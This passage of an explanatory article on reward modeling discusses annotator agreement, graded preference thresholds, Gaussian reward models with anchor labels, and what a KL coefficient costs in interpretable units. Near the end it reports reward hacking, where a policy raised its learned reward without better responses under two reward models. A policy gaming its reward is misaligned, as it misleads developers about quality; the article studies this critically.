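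| Agreement among the four annotators | 55.6% |

Response time did no better than a random order. For a typical annotator, it had a correlation of −0.08 with agreement and +0.47 with text length. The recorded time also covered other tasks, such as writing justifications, so a simpler labeling procedure might give a better signal.

Agreement worked best, matching the final Bradley–Terry score with about 30% fewer pairs. But each agreement score used four annotations, so this method required fewer pairs but not fewer labels. Agreement also summarizes repeated labels, so it measures the reward gap only relative to the noise.

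### Graded judgments

In many datasets, labelers grade how much better one response is than another. *Beyond Binary Preferences* (Afsharrad, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) models these grades with thresholds. The labeler perceives the gap between the responses with some error, and the grade depends on which thresholds the perceived gap exceeds.

For example, suppose labelers choose between "B is better", "A is slightly better" and "A is much better". They favor A whenever the perceived gap is above zero, and choose "much better" when it is above a second threshold.

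| True gap | Noise scale s | Threshold for "much" | B better | A slightly better | A much better |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 2 | 27% | 46% | 27% |
| 1 | 2 | 2 | 38% | 24% | 38% |
| 0.5 | 1 | 2 | 38% | 44% | 18% |
| 0.5 | 1 | 1 | 38% | 24% | 38% |

Doubling the noise and halving the gap both raise the share of votes for B to 38%. If the threshold for "much better" stays at 2, the grades distinguish the two cases, because noisier labelers say "much better" more often and labelers facing a smaller gap say it less often. But if labelers face half the gap and their threshold is also halved, they give exactly the same answers as noisier labelers, as the last row shows. Graded judgments can therefore be used to compare the noise of two groups only if both groups mean the same thing by each grade.

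Afsharrad and colleagues fix the size of the errors and learn the thresholds along with the reward, so the reward and thresholds are both in units of labeler noise. They prove that, without regularization, the rewards and thresholds can grow without limit if some solution puts every training example in its correct interval. On held-out data, the predicted grade was within one level of the actual grade about 85% of the time.

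Older methods assign numbers to grades of preference by hand, and these numbers affect the unit of reward. One method that Afsharrad and colleagues describe treats four grades as probabilities of 0.95, 0.85, 0.75 and 0.65. A pair fitted on its own then gets a learned reward gap of 2.9 at the top grade or 0.6 at the bottom grade, however noisy the labelers were. Another method, from Llama 2, subtracts a margin of up to 3 from the learned gap before computing the loss, which pushes the gaps up. Changing the margins would change κ even if β and the labels stayed the same.

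### Anchor labels for a Gaussian reward model

A Gaussian reward model outputs two numbers for each response, a mean reward m and a standard deviation u. The perceived value of the response varies around m, more widely when people disagree about it. The probability that A beats B is

Φ((m_A − m_B)/√(u_A² + u_B²)),

where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard Gaussian. The model seems to separate reward from noise, but multiplying every m and every u by the same positive number leaves the probability unchanged. Fang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance*, prove this for a single multiplier applied to the whole dataset. Since labelers compare only responses to the same prompt, each prompt could have its own multiplier too. Without further information, a Gaussian reward model could thus report large means and large noise on one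 prompt and small ones on another for no reason.

Fang and colleagues resolve this with anchor labels, which judge a response on its own. Each response gets two yes-or-no labels, stating whether its quality reaches a low threshold τ₁ and a high threshold τ₂. Let q₁ and q₂ be the probabilities of a yes, and let z₁ and z₂ be the Gaussian quantiles that correspond to them, so that Φ(z₁) = q₁ and Φ(z₂) = q₂. Then (m − τ₁)/u = z₁ and (m − τ₂)/u = z₂. Subtracting one equation from the other gives

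**u = (τ₂ − τ₁)/(z₁ − z₂) and m = τ₁ + u·z₁.**

For example, suppose the thresholds are 4 and 7 on a ten-point scale. If 84% of ratings reach 4 and 50% reach 7, z₁ is 1 and z₂ is 0, so the standard deviation is 3 points and the mean is 7. If 98% reach 4 and 50% reach 7, the mean is still 7 but the standard deviation is about 1.5. One threshold would not be enough because it gives one equation for two unknowns, the mean and the standard deviation.

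The anchor puts rewards in the units of the rating scale, so calling the thresholds 8 and 14 would double every mean and standard deviation. The method also assumes that the thresholds mean the same on every prompt. If raters are strict about essays and lenient about jokes, that difference in strictness will show up as a difference in the responses' estimated rewards. The other assumptions are that the errors are Gaussian and that people are as noisy when they rate one response as when they compare two.

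### How well anchors work in practice

Fang and colleagues ran simulations in which they knew the true means and standard deviations and drew the anchor labels from the same perceived values that the model assumes. They trained on 10,000 examples and repeated the experiment with 20 random seeds. The model with anchors recovered the means and standard deviations better than the Gaussian model without them, even when 40% of the anchor labels were randomly changed.

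The real datasets had no such labels, so Fang and colleagues made them from the scores of either Skywork, an existing reward model, or a DeepSeek language model used as a judge. They set the thresholds at the 25th and 75th percentiles of the scores. The table gives accuracy on RewardBench, an earlier version of the benchmark above, for reward models with 1 billion parameters.

| Training data (number of pairs) | Bradley–Terry | Gaussian, no anchors | Skywork anchors | DeepSeek-V4-Pro anchors |
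|---|---|---|---|---|
| MultiPref (8,000) | 44.7% | 48.1% | 67.0% | 55.6% |
| HelpSteer2 (9,000) | 72.2% | 68.7% | 74.9% | 73.5% |
| HelpSteer3 (20,000) | 69.1% | 65.7% | 71.6% | 70.0% |
| PersonalLLM (40,000) | 71.3% | 70.6% | 71.7% | 71.7% |

The largest gain is on MultiPref, where both models without anchors did worse than guessing. Elsewhere the gains over Bradley–Terry are below 3 points. On PPE-P, a second benchmark, Skywork anchors never added more than 1.3 points. The 8-billion-parameter model's accuracy on HelpSteer2 was 88.2% without anchors and between 87.6% and 88.8% with them.

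These gains may come from knowledge that the anchor labels pass on from Skywork, a much better judge, rather than from separating noise from reward. Skywork's own scores reach 93.1% on RewardBench, and none of the baselines received the anchor labels. Training a model with a fixed standard deviation on the same labels would help distinguish the two explanations.

It is also unclear whose noise the fitted standard deviations measure. Skywork gives a response the same score every time, so its anchor labels contain no disagreement between people. In PersonalLLM, even the "labelers" that disagree are ten reward models. Because the thresholds are percentiles, the standard deviations are measured in units of the spread of Skywork's or DeepSeek's scores over the training responses. A more varied set of responses would change that unit, as it does when developers divide rewards by their standard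 deviation.

Fang and colleagues then used the reward models to train a language model, with a KL coefficient of 0.02 throughout. Training soon went wrong with two of the rewards, the Gaussian model without anchors and a Bradley–Terry model fitted to majority votes, but stayed stable with the anchored models. They attribute the failures to reward hacking, in which a policy raises its learned reward without giving better responses. But they also found that majority votes produce larger reward gaps than vote shares do. Unless the training code rescaled the rewards, the same KL coefficient therefore restrained the policy less under the majority-vote model, which could by itself explain why that policy went wrong sooner. The anchored models also did better in best-of-n sampling, which does not depend on the scale of the rewards, so at least part of their advantage has another cause.

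### The price of a nat

The unit in each of these methods comes from outside the comparisons. It may be an inserted error, a decision threshold, the meaning of "much better" or a point on a rating scale. Choices between gambles also need an outside unit, because they determine utility only up to a positive multiple. A developer can still pick a unit, measure s in it and compute κ.

With inserted factual errors, s was 0.46 errors. At β = 0.1, κ is therefore about 0.046 errors per nat, so training will move the policy one nat further from the reference if this removes at least one error from every 22 responses. That is much easier to interpret than "β = 0.1". But the labels can't show whether 22 is the right number, because labelers see only the two texts, not how likely the reference policy is to produce them. With better data about people's judgments, the developer can measure how much a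 response improves, but still has to decide how much improvement justifies another nat.
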